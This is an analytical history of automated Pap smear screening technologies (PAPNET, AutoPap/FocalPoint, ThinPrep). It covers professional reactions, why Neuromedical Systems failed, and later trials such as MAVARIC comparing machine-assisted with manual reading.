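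In October, eight months after CAP's letter, the FDA approved Neuromedical's claim that PAPNET far outperformed manual rereading, so the agency evidently did not consider all of the company's emphasis on missed smears misleading. The quarrel made it harder for laboratories to choose between products. One director at a national laboratory told In Vivo that the companies had prepared their data so differently that "people can't make rational decisions about these products."

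### What the professional societies said

In 1998, the Committee on Gynecologic Practice of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) concluded that the new Pap smear techniques were not the standard of care and that it could not recommend their routine use, given the cost and the lack of data. Relias Media's *ACOG doesn't endorse automated Pap smears* reports that the committee accepted that the techniques reduced false negatives, and that it credited PAPNET with helping readers recognize small-cell cancers and smears with very few abnormal cells. But most of the extra findings were ASCUS or low-grade lesions, and no one had shown that the techniques prevented invasive cancer or improved survival.

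ACOG was asking for more evidence than the FDA had required, and more than the Pap smear had when doctors adopted it. But death rates had fallen over decades of Pap smear use, and PAPNET was an added expense. The Sydney results show that the committee was also right about the kind of lesion involved. Its caution is more persuasive because its members had reasons to welcome anything that might protect them from lawsuits.

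The committee said it issued the statement partly because aggressive advertising had "led many women to feel they are at greater risk" of undiagnosed cancer without the latest technology. Gynecologists were well placed to hear such fears, though the committee gave no figures for how common they were. Its statement covered several new techniques, so Neuromedical may not have been responsible for all the advertising.

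Other bodies emphasized the role of people. The CDC warned health officials in December 1997 that a laboratory with one of the machines was "not necessarily less likely to have a serious problem," because its staff still interpreted the smears. It advised officials considering the machines to find out what professional organizations thought. In June 1999 the American Society of Clinical Pathologists told Congress that a lack of screening killed more women than false negatives did, and that the country needed more trained cytotechnologists.

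Some doctors supported the new methods. Thomas Sedlacek, a gynecologist, praised PAPNET while serving on the FDA's panel. Oncology NEWS International reported in November 1998 that some physician groups had joined women's health advocates and the industry in pressing insurers to pay for enhanced screening.

### What the objectors objected to

Doubts about the evidence and the price are by far the best-documented objections. R. Marshall Austin, a pathologist in Charleston who helped run a CAP-sponsored conference on liability and quality in 1996, said it was "tough to sort out the hype from the science." He wanted prospective, controlled studies that compared the technologies with each other and with ordinary screening. Edward Kaufman, medical director of SmithKline Beecham's laboratories, didn't know how the machines would affect false negative rates in a large laboratory, and noted that,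 as then approved, they could only add to the laboratory's costs. His company was nevertheless trying out eight AutoPap machines in St. Louis.

William Tench, associate director of the Palomar Pomerado laboratory in California, used PAPNET and found that it revealed missed cases, but he gave it up because of the time it took and the expense of scanning, shipping and logging slides. AutoPap could rescreen all his negative slides for half as much. Tench owned stock in both companies, so he is unlikely to have opposed automation.

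His complaint about paperwork and cost is also the clearest evidence about sending slides away. Pathologists may also have disliked giving up control of their specimens, especially since a lost slide could create legal trouble, but there is little direct testimony that this determined their decisions. Neuromedical promised to return slides within two to four working days. The Sydney laboratory sent more than 56,000 slides to Hong Kong and still judged that PAPNET could fit into its routine.

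There is even less evidence that cytotechnologists opposed the machines to protect their jobs. Karen Andersen, president-elect of the California Association of Cytotechnologists, said in 1990 that "our eyes are more clever than the machine—so far." She was defending her profession's skill, and "so far" suggests some unease, but she was right about the machines of the time. A consultant from outside the profession told In Vivo that NeoPath would need excellent marketing to get cytotechnologists to trust a "black box," but that concern was about trust rather than jobs.

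Cytotechnologists had little reason to fear unemployment in the 1990s, because laboratories couldn't fill their posts and, until 1998, both machines were approved only for rechecking slides that a person had already read. Cytologists in Sydney found PAPNET easy to use. AutoPap's approval for primary screening was a more plausible threat to jobs, since the machine could remove a quarter of first readings. But in *How Pap test automation is playing out* (Titus, 2006), Gene Pawlick, who ran Kaiser Permanente's regional laboratories in northern California, called this reduction "a godsend" during the continuing staff shortage. He was speaking as a manager, and his staff may have seen it differently.

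Doctors resented marketing that went over their heads to patients, as CAP's letter and ACOG's statement show. Pawlick's later experience with liquid-based cytology helps explain why. His laboratory had studied the method at length and decided against it, but consumer advertising persuaded patients that they were missing something. At one stage, about two complaints a day reached him personally, despite his staff of 600.

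### How the test and its workforce had been fitted together

The sociologists Casper and Clarke offer a different way to understand these reactions. They observe that a good screening test should be fast, cheap and accurate, and that the Pap smear was never clearly any of these. It became the standard test because people spent decades adapting their work to its faults.

Pathologists resisted the Pap smear in the 1940s because they thought they would never have time to search so many slides for the few that mattered. Then the American Cancer Society, whose annual budget had grown from $102,000 in 1943 to more than $4 million in 1945, adopted the test and paid for research and training. Pathologists accepted the test, partly because they hoped to share the money. They still lacked the time to search the slides, so laboratories hired women at low pay to do it. In 1956 the cancer specialist Emerson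 Day wanted technicians to handle 90% of screening without a pathologist, and Ruth Graham, a leading figure in the field, wrote that a negative diagnosis was "the entire responsibility of the cytotechnician." Technicians had very little authority despite this responsibility, and in 1990 *Working Woman* magazine listed the job among the ten worst for women.

Laboratory workers told Casper and Clarke that laboratories also kept the smear cheap by charging more for other tests. Experts in different places could not agree on how to classify doubtful cells, so doctors and their local laboratories learned each other's habits by discussing particular smears and the later biopsy results. Casper and Clarke suspect that these local understandings did more than any official classification to keep the test effective.

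Engineers had to work within these arrangements. At a 1968 conference, two of them listed compatibility with existing ways of collecting cells among the requirements for an automated screener, and other enthusiasts promised that computers would not put anyone in cytology out of a job. By this reasoning, AutoPap suited laboratories better than PAPNET did. Laboratories could run AutoPap on site, and it took over a recheck that the law already required. With PAPNET, they had to add a step and send the slide away, and the patient received a separate bill for a test whose price laboratories had always worked to keep low.

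This explanation is plausible, but Casper and Clarke did not test it. They wrote while, by their description, the FDA was still considering PAPNET, so they had no evidence of how laboratories reacted to the product on sale. Their account also can't distinguish laboratories that might reject a $35 recheck because it disturbed their routine from those that might reject it because it found too little for the money.

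#### The HPV test as a comparison

The HPV test entered the same system a few years later. Hogarth, Hopkins and Rodriguez found in *A molecular monopoly* (2012) that the institutions built around the Pap smear helped the HPV test, a potential rival, become established. In the later *Technological accretion in diagnostics*, Hogarth, Hopkins and Rotolo call this process "accretion", meaning that laboratories added new tests to the old one instead of replacing it.

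The first commercial HPV test, approved in 1988, sold poorly, partly because no one had shown that it helped patients. Digene, which took over the business, spent an estimated $20 million to $30 million on clinical studies in the 1990s and supplied free kits for a $21 million federal trial. It also sought the modest role of sorting women with ASCUS smears for its test. In 2001 the American society of colposcopy specialists recommended the test for that purpose. Seven of the 41 people in its working groups disclosed ties to Digene. By 2003 the company had 62% of the potential market for that use, and insurance coverage for the test was nearly universal.

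In 2005 Digene, like Neuromedical before it, ran advertisements warning women, "You're not failing your Pap test, but it might be failing you." Marcia Angell, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, accused the company of trying to frighten women. Over six months, Digene's American test revenue rose by 42%, and by 85% to 115% in the cities where it had advertised most heavily.

So consumer advertising could offend doctors without making a product fail. PAPNET was also not the only product with paid advisers and industry ties. Unlike Neuromedical, Digene had the support of a large public trial, a professional guideline and insurers before it advertised. The comparison isn't exact, because an HPV test could spare a woman with an ASCUS smear a colposcopy, while a PAPNET recheck was more likely to lead to one.

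### Whether "resistance" is a fair word

For the most part, doctors had no good reason to accept PAPNET as a routine recheck. Austin asked in 1996 for controlled comparisons with ordinary screening, and when researchers carried them out, PAPNET found about as many lesions as people did. ACOG asked whether the new techniques prevented cancer, and the Finnish trial later found no difference when PAPNET was part of the first screening. Neither result shows whether a PAPNET recheck would have helped women whose laboratories were careless, but the companies had not shown that either.

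The critics were less convincing about their own error rates. Austin and others said good laboratories missed 5% to 7% of abnormal smears, while Nelson said that even laboratories that thought themselves extremely accurate missed one in four. In Sydney, the PAPNET recheck added 266 abnormal smears to the 3,840 the laboratory had already found. If all 266 were truly abnormal, the laboratory had missed at least 6.5%, and more if PAPNET's reviewers missed some too. Austin's range was therefore close to the minimum for a careful laboratory. Pathologists had an interest in a low figure because each miss could lead to a lawsuit.

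"Resistance" describes the pathologists of the 1940s, who dismissed the Pap smear before anyone had tried it on a large scale, better than it describes the skeptics of the 1990s. Several of those skeptics were waiting for a machine that did more. Tench predicted in 1996 that demand for an automated primary screener would "explode." By 2006 Austin was using a newer machine in his own laboratory in Pittsburgh. He told Titus that computer-assisted screening was "a powerful tool" and that laboratories would be more or less required to use it if people understood its value.

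## Why did the companies fail?

Neuromedical Systems ended 1995 with $114 million in cash and filed for bankruptcy a little over three years later. NeoPath, which was also losing money, merged with AutoCyte, a maker of equipment for liquid-based slides. Cytyc, however, prospered. Its ThinPrep test, another form of liquid-based cytology, changed how laboratories made slides, but people still read them.

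### Neuromedical Systems

Rutenberg founded Neuromedical in 1988 and, until 1992, raised some of its money by selling territorial licenses to market PAPNET. Until the FDA approved the test in November 1995, the company could charge American laboratories only enough to recover some of its costs. It planned to launch the test commercially on December 1 at $18 a slide, and The Gray Sheet's *Neuromedical Systems' Launching Papnet Analyzer Dec. 1* reported that the company expected to raise $75.1 million by selling shares to the public. According to In Vivo's *Demise of a Wall Street Star*, the offering was the most successful stock market debut by a diagnostics company that year, and investors valued Neuromedical at $400 million.

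Edgar, in *Casting A Net*, put the company's 1995 revenue at $2.5 million, so investors were paying 160 times annual sales. They were betting on the size of the market. Rechecking all 48 million normal American smears at $18 each would have brought in $864 million a year.

In the first half of 1996, the company spent more than ten times what it earned. The figures come from Neuromedical Systems' *Form 10-Q* (1996):

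| | First half of 1995 | First half of 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.1 million | $1.7 million |
| Cost of providing the test | $2.9 million | $3.6 million |
| Marketing and sales | $2.1 million | $7.4 million |
| Research and development | $2.6 million | $3.1 million |
| Administration | $2.4 million | $3.6 million |
| Net loss | $8.9 million | $14.2 million |

The company spent twice as much providing the test as it charged for it, because it had built scanning and manufacturing capacity that it was barely using. Marketing spending rose by $5.3 million from a year earlier, but revenue rose by only $0.6 million. To cover its costs at $18 a slide, the company would have needed about 2 million slides a year, or 4% of normal American smears, even if scanning them had cost nothing extra. Its revenue for the half-year was equivalent to about 93,000 slides at that price. By the end of June,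 138 laboratories could offer the test, but only 75 American laboratories had sent in any slides that quarter, though some of the others had only just joined.

The company had used $18.3 million of its cash in six months and had $95.8 million left. At that rate, the money would have run out in early 1999, and the company intended to spend faster. It was counting on a surge in demand once it began advertising to women.

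The expected surge did not come. The Dark Report reported a share price of under $3 in February 1998, down from $24 two years before. Paul Sohmer, who had run a genetics services company, became chief executive in November 1997, according to The Wall Street Transcript's *Paul R. Sohmer* (1998). The company shifted its marketing from patients and their doctors to laboratories, and offered discounts to laboratories that rechecked all their normal slides. It also began designing a scanner that laboratories could run themselves, and decided to seek approval for primary screening.

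NetMed's accounts give an idea of how few slides PAPNET rechecked. NetMed held the PAPNET license for five states and the Chicago area, and was entitled to half of the net revenue from slides there. Its royalties rose from $102,813 in 1996 to $893,608 in 1997, according to NetMed's *Form 10-K/A No. 1* (1998), partly because it had merged with other license holders. In 1998, with the same territory, they fell to $399,848. At $18 a slide, those royalties represent about 99,000 slides in 1997 and 44,000 in 1998, or somewhat more if many laboratories got discounts. The territory held 16.5% of the American population, so its women would have had about 8 million smears a year. PAPNET therefore rechecked little more than 1% of them in 1997.

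The license was also expensive for Neuromedical, which kept only about $9 of its $18 a slide in a sixth of the country. Investors in NetMed did badly too. NetMed (1997) valued its shares held by outsiders at $72.8 million in March 1997, about 700 times its 1996 royalties, but two years later they were worth $1.3 million.

By early 1999, Neuromedical had stopped paying royalties to NetMed. On March 16, it announced that its Dutch subsidiary had begun insolvency proceedings and that it had closed its German operations. On March 25, it agreed to sell its intellectual property to AutoCyte for about $12 million (*Asset Purchase Agreement*, 1999), and it announced its bankruptcy the next day. The American trials of PAPNET for primary screening were nearly finished. Shareholders had put more than $175 million into the company by mid-1996.

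The sale also affected a long patent dispute between Neuromedical and NeoPath. Neuromedical had sued NeoPath in July 1996, alleging that AutoPap used its patented technology, and expected the case to cost a significant amount that year and the next. NeoPath sued back in March 1997 over three of its own patents. According to The Gray Sheet's *Neuromedical Systems v. NeoPath*, a federal court in New York refused to stop NeoPath from making and selling AutoPap before a trial. After the bankruptcy, NeoPath agreed to pay about half of the $12 million and share ownership with AutoCyte, which gave it a half share in the patents that Neuromedical had accused it of infringing.

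### NeoPath and AutoCyte

NeoPath, founded in January 1989, went public in January 1995, almost a year before Neuromedical. It sold to laboratories from the start. SmithKline Beecham's laboratories agreed in October 1995 to take 12 to 15 machines and bought ten more in June 1997. Corning, soon renamed Quest Diagnostics, also signed up, and The Gray Sheet reported that Corning expected to install its first machine in Illinois in January 1996. Laboratory Corporation of America, the third national chain, agreed that March to try the system.

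The national laboratory chains were the right customers, but their orders were modest. One AutoPap could process at least 40,000 conventional slides a year, so SmithKline's 22 to 25 machines could handle about a million. Each national chain read five or six million smears a year.

In May 1998, NeoPath won approval for primary screening, which Neuromedical was still seeking. Thirteen months later, NeoPath agreed to merge with AutoCyte. NeoPath's head, Alan Nelson, and AutoCyte's, James Powell, explained why to The Dark Report (1999). Customers had told NeoPath that they wanted one package that both prepared and screened slides, but NeoPath had no preparation system. AutoPap was approved only for conventional smears, so it had fewer slides to read as laboratories switched to liquid-based ones. NeoPath had talked to Cytyc about a trial of AutoPap on ThinPrep slides, but Nelson said the discussions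 "were not conclusive."

AutoCyte could supply the liquid-based preparation system that NeoPath lacked. The FDA approved this system, PREP, on June 17, 1999. Both companies were still using up their cash, with a little over $20 million left between them, and they expected a merger to save $6 million a year. They completed it on October 1 under the name TriPath Imaging, according to Medtech Insight's *TriPath Imaging, Inc*. NeoPath had failed as an independent company, but its machine, AutoPap, stayed on the market, and TriPath applied to the FDA to use it on PREP slides. Becton Dickinson, a large medical supplier, bought TriPath in December 2006.

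### What each product offered a laboratory

The three products came into the laboratory's work at different points:

| | PAPNET | AutoPap | ThinPrep |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the laboratory used it | After a person had read the slide as normal | After a normal reading, then from 1998 before the first reading | Before anyone read the slide |
| Work it replaced | None | The random recheck, then up to a quarter of first readings | The doctor's smearing of cells onto glass |
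| Where it ran | The company's scanning centers | The laboratory | The laboratory |
| Main cost | $18 a slide | $8 to $12 a slide | $9.75 a slide in supplies, plus equipment at about $30,000 |

A laboratory that sold PAPNET had to reopen a report it could already have sent out. For each test, it paid $18, charged the patient the recommended price of $35, and had $17 left to cover shipping, reviewing 128 pictures and sending a second bill. The review nearly always found nothing, so the patient got the same report she would have received without it. When the review did find something, the laboratory had to admit that its first reading was wrong.

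With ThinPrep, each woman still had one slide, one reading and one report. The laboratory could bill for it under its own code as a different kind of Pap test, and the doctor could offer it to every patient. Cytyc could also point out that ThinPrep addressed sampling error, which was the larger source of error and which no rereading machine could reduce. Supporters of liquid-based slides said that an ordinary smear put only about 20% of the collected cells on the glass, while rinsing the brush in a vial captured more than 90%, though collecting more cells does not necessarily mean finding more disease.

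Cytyc was slow to profit from this. In February 1998, The Dark Report noted that none of the field's publicly traded companies had done well for investors, and expectations of higher revenue had not yet lifted Cytyc's shares. Laboratories were generally losing money on Pap smears, so they had trouble covering even $9.75 unless an insurer paid more. Later that year, the trade article *Progress in Cervical Cancer Screening* reported that Cytyc was doing quite well in seeking attractive payment, while Neuromedical was struggling to keep laboratories interested.

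ThinPrep became the leading Pap test in the United States. In 2007 Hologic, a maker of women's health equipment, bought Cytyc for about $6.2 billion, more than 500 times the price of PAPNET's patents, though Cytyc also sold surgical products by then. ThinPrep had benefited from the HPV test, which specialists recommended from 2001 for women with ASCUS smears, because a laboratory could run it on the leftover fluid without calling the woman back. That advantage came too late to explain Neuromedical's bankruptcy.

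### Testing the explanations

#### Price

PAPNET cost a laboratory nearly twice as much per slide as ThinPrep's supplies. But a low price was not enough to make a company profitable. AutoPap was much cheaper than PAPNET and replaced work that the law already required, yet its maker, NeoPath, still lost money. Neuromedical could not easily have cut PAPNET's price, because it was already spending two dollars to provide the test for each dollar it took in and would have needed far more slides to bring that cost down.

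#### Lack of insurance payment

NetMed told its investors that inadequate insurance payment had been "a key factor" in limiting revenue. Medicare and most states' Medicaid programs, which cover people with low incomes, paid little or nothing for PAPNET. NetMed had an interest in blaming insurers rather than the product, but its experience in Ontario supports the claim. PAPNET's Canadian revenue fell when laboratories there stopped sending a minimum number of slides each month and began sending only those from women who would pay for the test.

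Coverage did not guarantee sales, though, since doctors still had to order the test and laboratories had to offer it. When the provider network MagnaCare agreed to cover PAPNET, Neuromedical estimated that a quarter of MagnaCare's 3 million members would receive the test, according to The Gray Sheet, but it expected monthly sales of only $30,000. At $30 to $40 a test, that is at most 1,000 tests a month, or 12,000 a year among 750,000 people.

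Low sales also made insurance coverage harder to get, because few laboratories used the tests and so there were few claims. New billing codes for automated readings took effect in the late 1990s, but The Dark Report wrote in 1999 that insurers seemed to take little notice of them until claims arrived regularly.

#### Approval only for rechecking

Because of the FDA's restriction, PAPNET could add to an American laboratory's work but not replace any of it. Neuromedical was slow to seek broader approval. The Gray Sheet's *NSI To Begin Papnet Primary Screening Clinical Trials This Month* reported that the company expected to start its trials in July 1998, two years after NeoPath had applied.

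Sales abroad suggest that a broader U.S. approval would not have rescued the company by itself. Laboratories in Europe could use PAPNET for any purpose, including primary screening, and most of its commercial revenue up to mid-1996 came from outside the United States. But that revenue was tiny, and the Dutch subsidiary became insolvent before the parent company did. NeoPath won approval for primary screening and still needed a merger a year later. The U.S. restriction kept PAPNET from saving labor and must have hurt sales, but removing it would only have given the company a chance to compete.

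#### Shipping the slides

By early 1998, Neuromedical's new managers had acknowledged two mistakes, according to The Dark Report. One was marketing to women by emphasizing the dangers of the Pap smear, which had annoyed doctors. The other was scanning slides in central facilities instead of placing machines in laboratories. Jack Henneman, who ran the American business, said the company would eventually stop shipping slides to a central facility.

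The scanning centers inconvenienced customers and also hurt the company financially. It had to build them before it had enough slides to keep them busy, while NeoPath could add one machine at a time as laboratories signed contracts. But central scanning also let a small laboratory try PAPNET without buying a scanner. By 1998 the company had introduced a scanner abroad that laboratories could use themselves, but it came too late to show whether the change would have won back many customers.

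#### Weak evidence and professional opposition

In January 1998, O'Leary and colleagues published the study that did most to damage PAPNET's reputation, but investors had already given up on the company. NetMed's shares, whose value depended largely on PAPNET, fell from over $9 in early 1997 to between $2 and $4.50 in the last quarter of that year. ACOG refused to recommend the machine in 1998, and the large trials in Britain, Australia and Finland reported during or after the bankruptcy. These events came too late to have started the decline, though doubts about the evidence were common in 1996.

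Unfavorable assessments could have made a recovery harder. CEDIT's *Computer assisted analysis system for cervico-vaginal smears* (1998), an assessment for the public hospitals of Paris, concluded that a PAPNET recheck found precancerous lesions no better than a manual one and cost six times as much. It advised the hospitals' pathology departments against using PAPNET for rechecks. Large buyers that asked for evidence were therefore likely to reject it, which left individual patients as the main market.

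Weak evidence did not stop ThinPrep, however. No one had shown that it prevented cancer either, and ACOG had not recommended any of the new techniques for routine use. AutoCyte told investors that it, too, would have to convince laboratories, insurers and doctors of the limitations of the ordinary smear. But ThinPrep required much less of laboratories than PAPNET did, and gave them a better way to get paid.

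#### Competition from ThinPrep

The FDA approved ThinPrep in May 1996, six months after PAPNET, so the two competed for most of PAPNET's time on the market. A gynecologist who wanted to offer patients something better than an ordinary smear could now choose ThinPrep's new kind of slide instead of a PAPNET recheck. Neuromedical evidently saw ThinPrep as a serious threat. In July 1997, one of its directors joined a petition asking the FDA to reconsider ThinPrep's approval, and the two companies went to court, each accusing the other of disparaging its products. They settled in October 1998.

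ThinPrep had not yet won the market when PAPNET failed to find customers in 1996 and 1997. It more likely kept Neuromedical from recovering when the company later turned to primary screening. By then, laboratories were considering a switch to liquid-based slides, and Neuromedical had to include them in its trials.

#### The most likely cause

Neuromedical probably failed mainly because of the kind of service it sold. PAPNET was an extra reading of a slide that a laboratory had already declared normal. It saved the laboratory no work, most insurers would not pay for it, and a woman who bought it had little chance of learning anything new. The narrow approval and the shipping made these problems worse. The company might have survived longer as a small specialist service for women at high risk, but it had built scanning centers and hired a sales force for a mass market.

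### The mammography comparison

The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms in 1998. The software marked suspicious places on the image, and a radiologist looked again and decided whether they mattered. PAPNET had divided the work in a similar way, and some of the early evidence was also similar. Researchers ran the mammogram software on old images from women who later turned out to have cancer, and it marked many lesions that radiologists had missed.

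The big difference was payment. In 2000, Congress provided for an extra Medicare payment for using the software, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Large studies of its performance in ordinary practice came after Congress had acted. In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that biopsies rose by about 20% at clinics that adopted the software, with no clear improvement in finding cancer. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 digital mammograms read with and without it, and found that it improved no measure of accuracy.

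If Medicare had paid for PAPNET in 1996, many laboratories would probably have bought it, and the results of the Australian and Finnish trials might have come out after it was already routine. Besides being paid for, the mammography software was quicker to use, since a radiologist could check its marks in moments without sending anything away. But it spread without good evidence that it helped patients, so a lack of such evidence can't be what kept PAPNET small. Insurers' reluctance to pay for PAPNET saved them money on a recheck with little proven benefit, though that may not have been their reason.

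An insurer's list of covered tests is also a poor guide to what laboratories use. In 2026, the American insurer Aetna's policy *Cervical Cancer Screening and Diagnosis* still described PAPNET as a "medically necessary adjunct" to screening, 27 years after its maker went bankrupt. No one sells PAPNET, so keeping it on the list costs Aetna nothing. The same policy classes screening by artificial intelligence as unproven.

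## Did the next generation of machines do better?

Computers returned to cervical screening as part of ThinPrep, the product that had done well while PAPNET failed. On June 6, 2003, the FDA approved Cytyc's ThinPrep Imaging System, which selects 22 places on a ThinPrep slide for a cytotechnologist to examine under a motorized microscope. PAPNET had divided the work in a similar way, but laboratories ran the new system themselves and used it for the first reading, and cytotechnologists looked at cells on the glass instead of pictures. AutoPap's owners renamed it FocalPoint and later added their own guided microscope.

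### A slide that suited the computer

Liquid-based slides have much less of the blood, mucus and overlapping cells that the early machines could not handle, so a program can find the edge of each nucleus more easily. They also help human readers. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) reports that in England the share of samples too poor to read fell from 9% in 2004–5 to 2.9% in 2007–8 as laboratories switched to liquid-based slides.

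Cytyc also required laboratories to use its own stain, which colors cells more darkly than the usual one. Because one company controlled both the preparation and the stain, the darkness of nuclei was easier to compare between slides. The machine still could not process 7.1% of the eligible slides in its main trial, and people had to read those unaided.

### Twenty-two fields

According to the FDA's summary of the evidence, reproduced in Innolitics' *THINPREP (R) IMAGING SYSTEM*, a laboratory loads up to 250 slides into a scanner, which records the coordinates of the cells most likely to matter. The microscope then moves to each of 22 fields of view (a field is the area visible through the lens at one time). If the cytotechnologist sees nothing abnormal, the slide is reported as normal. If anything looks suspicious, the cytotechnologist must search the whole slide, about 120 fields. For most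 slides, a person sees less than a fifth of the cell area.

The number 22 came from a small experiment. Two cytotechnologists read 208 slides by hand and then with different numbers of fields:

| Abnormal slides missed | By hand | 15 fields | 20 fields | 25 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cytotechnologist A | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Cytotechnologist B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Cytyc chose 20 fields and added two more for clusters of cells. In the experiment, both readers missed more slides with 25 fields than with 20, even though the extra fields should have given them more to find. The differences probably came from the readers' inconsistency, so the experiment is weak evidence for any particular number of fields.

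Cytyc also tested slides from 33 women with cancer. The 22 fields included cancerous or precancerous cells in every case, but a sample this small is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. In another test, on 50 abnormal slides, an average of 19 of the 22 fields contained abnormal cells. Slides like those are an easy test, because the difficult ones have only a few abnormal cells, in one or two fields.

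#### The approval trial

The main trial enrolled 10,742 patients at four American laboratories, and the analysis covered 9,550 slides. A cytotechnologist read each slide by hand, and the same person read it again with the machine at least 48 days later. Three independent pathologists reviewed every disagreement, every slide rated abnormal on both readings, and 5% of those rated normal on both.

| Abnormality counted | Sensitivity, by hand | Sensitivity, machine | Specificity, by hand | Specificity, machine |
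|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCUS or worse | 75.6% | 82.0% | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| LSIL or worse | 79.7% | 79.2% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| HSIL or worse | 74.1% | 79.9% | 99.4% | 99.6% |

Only the first gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, and it came almost entirely from doubtful cells (ASCUS). Readers using the machine found 44 more abnormal slides, of which 38 were ASCUS. For HSIL, the more important category, they called 2 of 138 slides normal, compared with 6 when slides were read by hand. That is encouraging, but the numbers are small and nobody checked the results against biopsies.

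The gain also varied widely between laboratories. Sensitivity for ASCUS or worse rose by 14.4 percentage points at the laboratory where manual reading was least sensitive and fell by 2.8 points at the one where it was most sensitive. A third laboratory gained 13.6 points even though its manual reading was already fairly sensitive, so the quality of manual reading doesn't fully explain the variation.

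Cytyc then changed the hardware and software and ran a smaller trial. It had 537 usable cases, including some chosen because they were abnormal. Sensitivity for HSIL or worse was 74.4% with the machine and 63.4% with manual screening. The FDA approved the system without asking its outside panel to vote, because it considered the evidence similar to what the panel had already reviewed.

### FocalPoint learns to point

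FocalPoint kept AutoPap's ranking and could still clear up to 25% of slides without a person reading them. It sorted the rest into five equal groups by how likely they were to be abnormal. It could read both conventional smears and slides made with AutoCyte's liquid-based preparation, later called SurePath. At first it gave the reader only a slide's rank. The guided version, FocalPoint GS, also showed the reader ten fields, and the reader searched the whole slide if anything in them looked suspicious.

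CancerNetwork's *FDA Approves New Imaging System to Enhance Cervical Cancer Detection* (2008) reported the approval of the guided version, the BD FocalPoint GS, that December. The manufacturer, Becton Dickinson, marketed it as a way to address detection errors, according to Health Imaging's *FDA grants PMA for BD FocalPoint GS Imaging System*.

David Wilbur, who had led the 1998 AutoPap trial, worked with colleagues to test the guided system on 12,313 slides, using expert rereading as the reference standard. According to Kitchener's team, sensitivity for HSIL or worse was 85.3% with the machine and 65.7% by hand. For LSIL or worse, the figures were 86.1% and 76.4%. The difference was not significant once ASCUS was included.

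These gains were much larger than Cytyc's, but specificity for HSIL or worse fell by 2.6 percentage points. For every 1,000 women without such a lesion, 26 more would be told they might have one. Some of the extra sensitivity may therefore have come from readers being more willing to call a cell high-grade.

### What happened when laboratories switched

Several American laboratories reported more abnormal smears after they bought the ThinPrep machine. In Lozano's comparison, which Kitchener and colleagues list, reports of HSIL or worse rose by 38%. Biopsies confirmed CIN2+ after 83% of HSIL reports with the machine and 84% without it. That share should have fallen if the extra reports had mostly been false alarms, so this is fairly good evidence that the laboratory was finding more real disease. But Lozano compared different groups of women, and other changes could have contributed to the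 rise.

In an Australian study by Roberts and colleagues, people read the same ThinPrep slides with the machine and by hand. Sensitivity for high-grade disease was 81.1% with the machine and 86.8% by hand, a difference of only five missed lesions. A much larger trial was needed, with biopsies and with each slide read both ways.

### The MAVARIC trial

Britain's health service funded that trial, MAVARIC (Manual Assessment Versus Automated Reading In Cytology). It collected samples from 73,266 women in Greater Manchester between March 2006 and February 2009, and included 72,837 of the women. One large laboratory read all the slides.

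The researchers randomly assigned doctors' practices to ThinPrep or SurePath, then assigned individual slides either to manual reading alone (24,566) or to both manual and machine-assisted reading (48,271). In the paired group, a cytotechnologist read the slide with the machine and left no marks on it. The slide then went back into the laboratory's ordinary work to be read by hand. The manual readers could not tell which slides the machine had already processed, and they found abnormalities at about the same rate in both groups, so they were probably not taking special care over the paired slides.

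The more serious of the two results determined each woman's follow-up. Women with high-grade results had a colposcopy, as did most women with milder changes and a positive HPV test. Biopsy could therefore confirm a lesion that only one method had detected, which had not been possible in most earlier trials.

| Lesion confirmed | Found both ways | Found only by hand | Found only with the machine | Relative sensitivity of the machine |
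|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIN2+ | 577 | 83 | 31 | 0.92 (0.89 to 0.95) |
| CIN3 or worse | 340 | 39 | 21 | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.99) |

Relative sensitivity is the number of lesions found with the machine divided by the number found by manual reading. For CIN2+ it is 608/660, or 0.92, so reading with the machine was 8% less sensitive. If manual reading finds 79% of lesions, as an earlier estimate suggested, reading with the machine would find about 73%. The loss of sensitivity was about the same for both brands, although the trial was too small to compare them reliably.

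Specificity was slightly better with the machine, at 97.3% compared with 96.8% for manual reading. That would have spared 260 of the 45,782 women without CIN2+ a referral. Kitchener and colleagues thought the extra referrals from manual reading were worthwhile, because about one in five revealed a CIN2+ lesion.

People using the machine found fewer lesions and raised fewer false alarms, probably partly because they were less willing to call a doubtful cell abnormal. But the extra smears flagged by hand did differ from normal ones. Among those with mild changes that had an HPV result, nearly half were positive, about three times the rate expected in women with normal smears.

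#### The cells were usually there

Three reviewers re-examined 61 CIN2+ cases that had been missed in screening with the machine. In 46 of them, the reviewers saw abnormal cells in the fields the machine had selected, so the person at the microscope had overlooked or dismissed those cells. In the other 15, the reviewers saw no abnormal cells in the selected fields.

That proportion may be too high. The reviewers didn't know the earlier readings, but every slide came from a woman with CIN2+, which gave them reason to look hard. Still, an Australian review by Halford and colleagues found that the selected fields contained abnormal cells in 31 of 37 similar misses.

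Some of the missed cells lay at the edge of a field of view. A person searching by hand overlaps neighboring fields and sees such cells twice, but the guided microscope jumps from one place to another. Several readers also found the work more monotonous. Inexperience is a less likely cause, since the misses were spread evenly over three years.

#### Time and money

Cytotechnologists read 19 or 20 slides an hour with the machines and eight or nine by hand. Over a working day the gain was smaller, at 60% to 80%, because they also had other work. English laboratories give every apparently normal slide a second look lasting about 90 seconds, which the machines did not shorten.

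Automation saved roughly as much in wages as the equipment cost. Each CIN2+ lesion cost £2,892 to find with automation and £2,838 by hand. Manual reading cost slightly more overall but found more lesions, so it would have been the better choice if the National Health Service (NHS) was willing to pay at least £5,000 for each additional lesion found. These figures assumed that the machines ran at full capacity, which would have required more slides than many English laboratories handled.

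A model of 10,000 women over their lifetimes predicted 72 cancers and 13 deaths with automated reading, compared with 69 and 12 with manual reading. Manual reading cost £27,863 for each additional year of life, within the range where British officials might accept or reject a treatment. When the model also counted the distress and treatment caused by false alarms, automation came out cheaper and better. But the researchers had little evidence on how long such distress lasts, and they advised great caution about that result.

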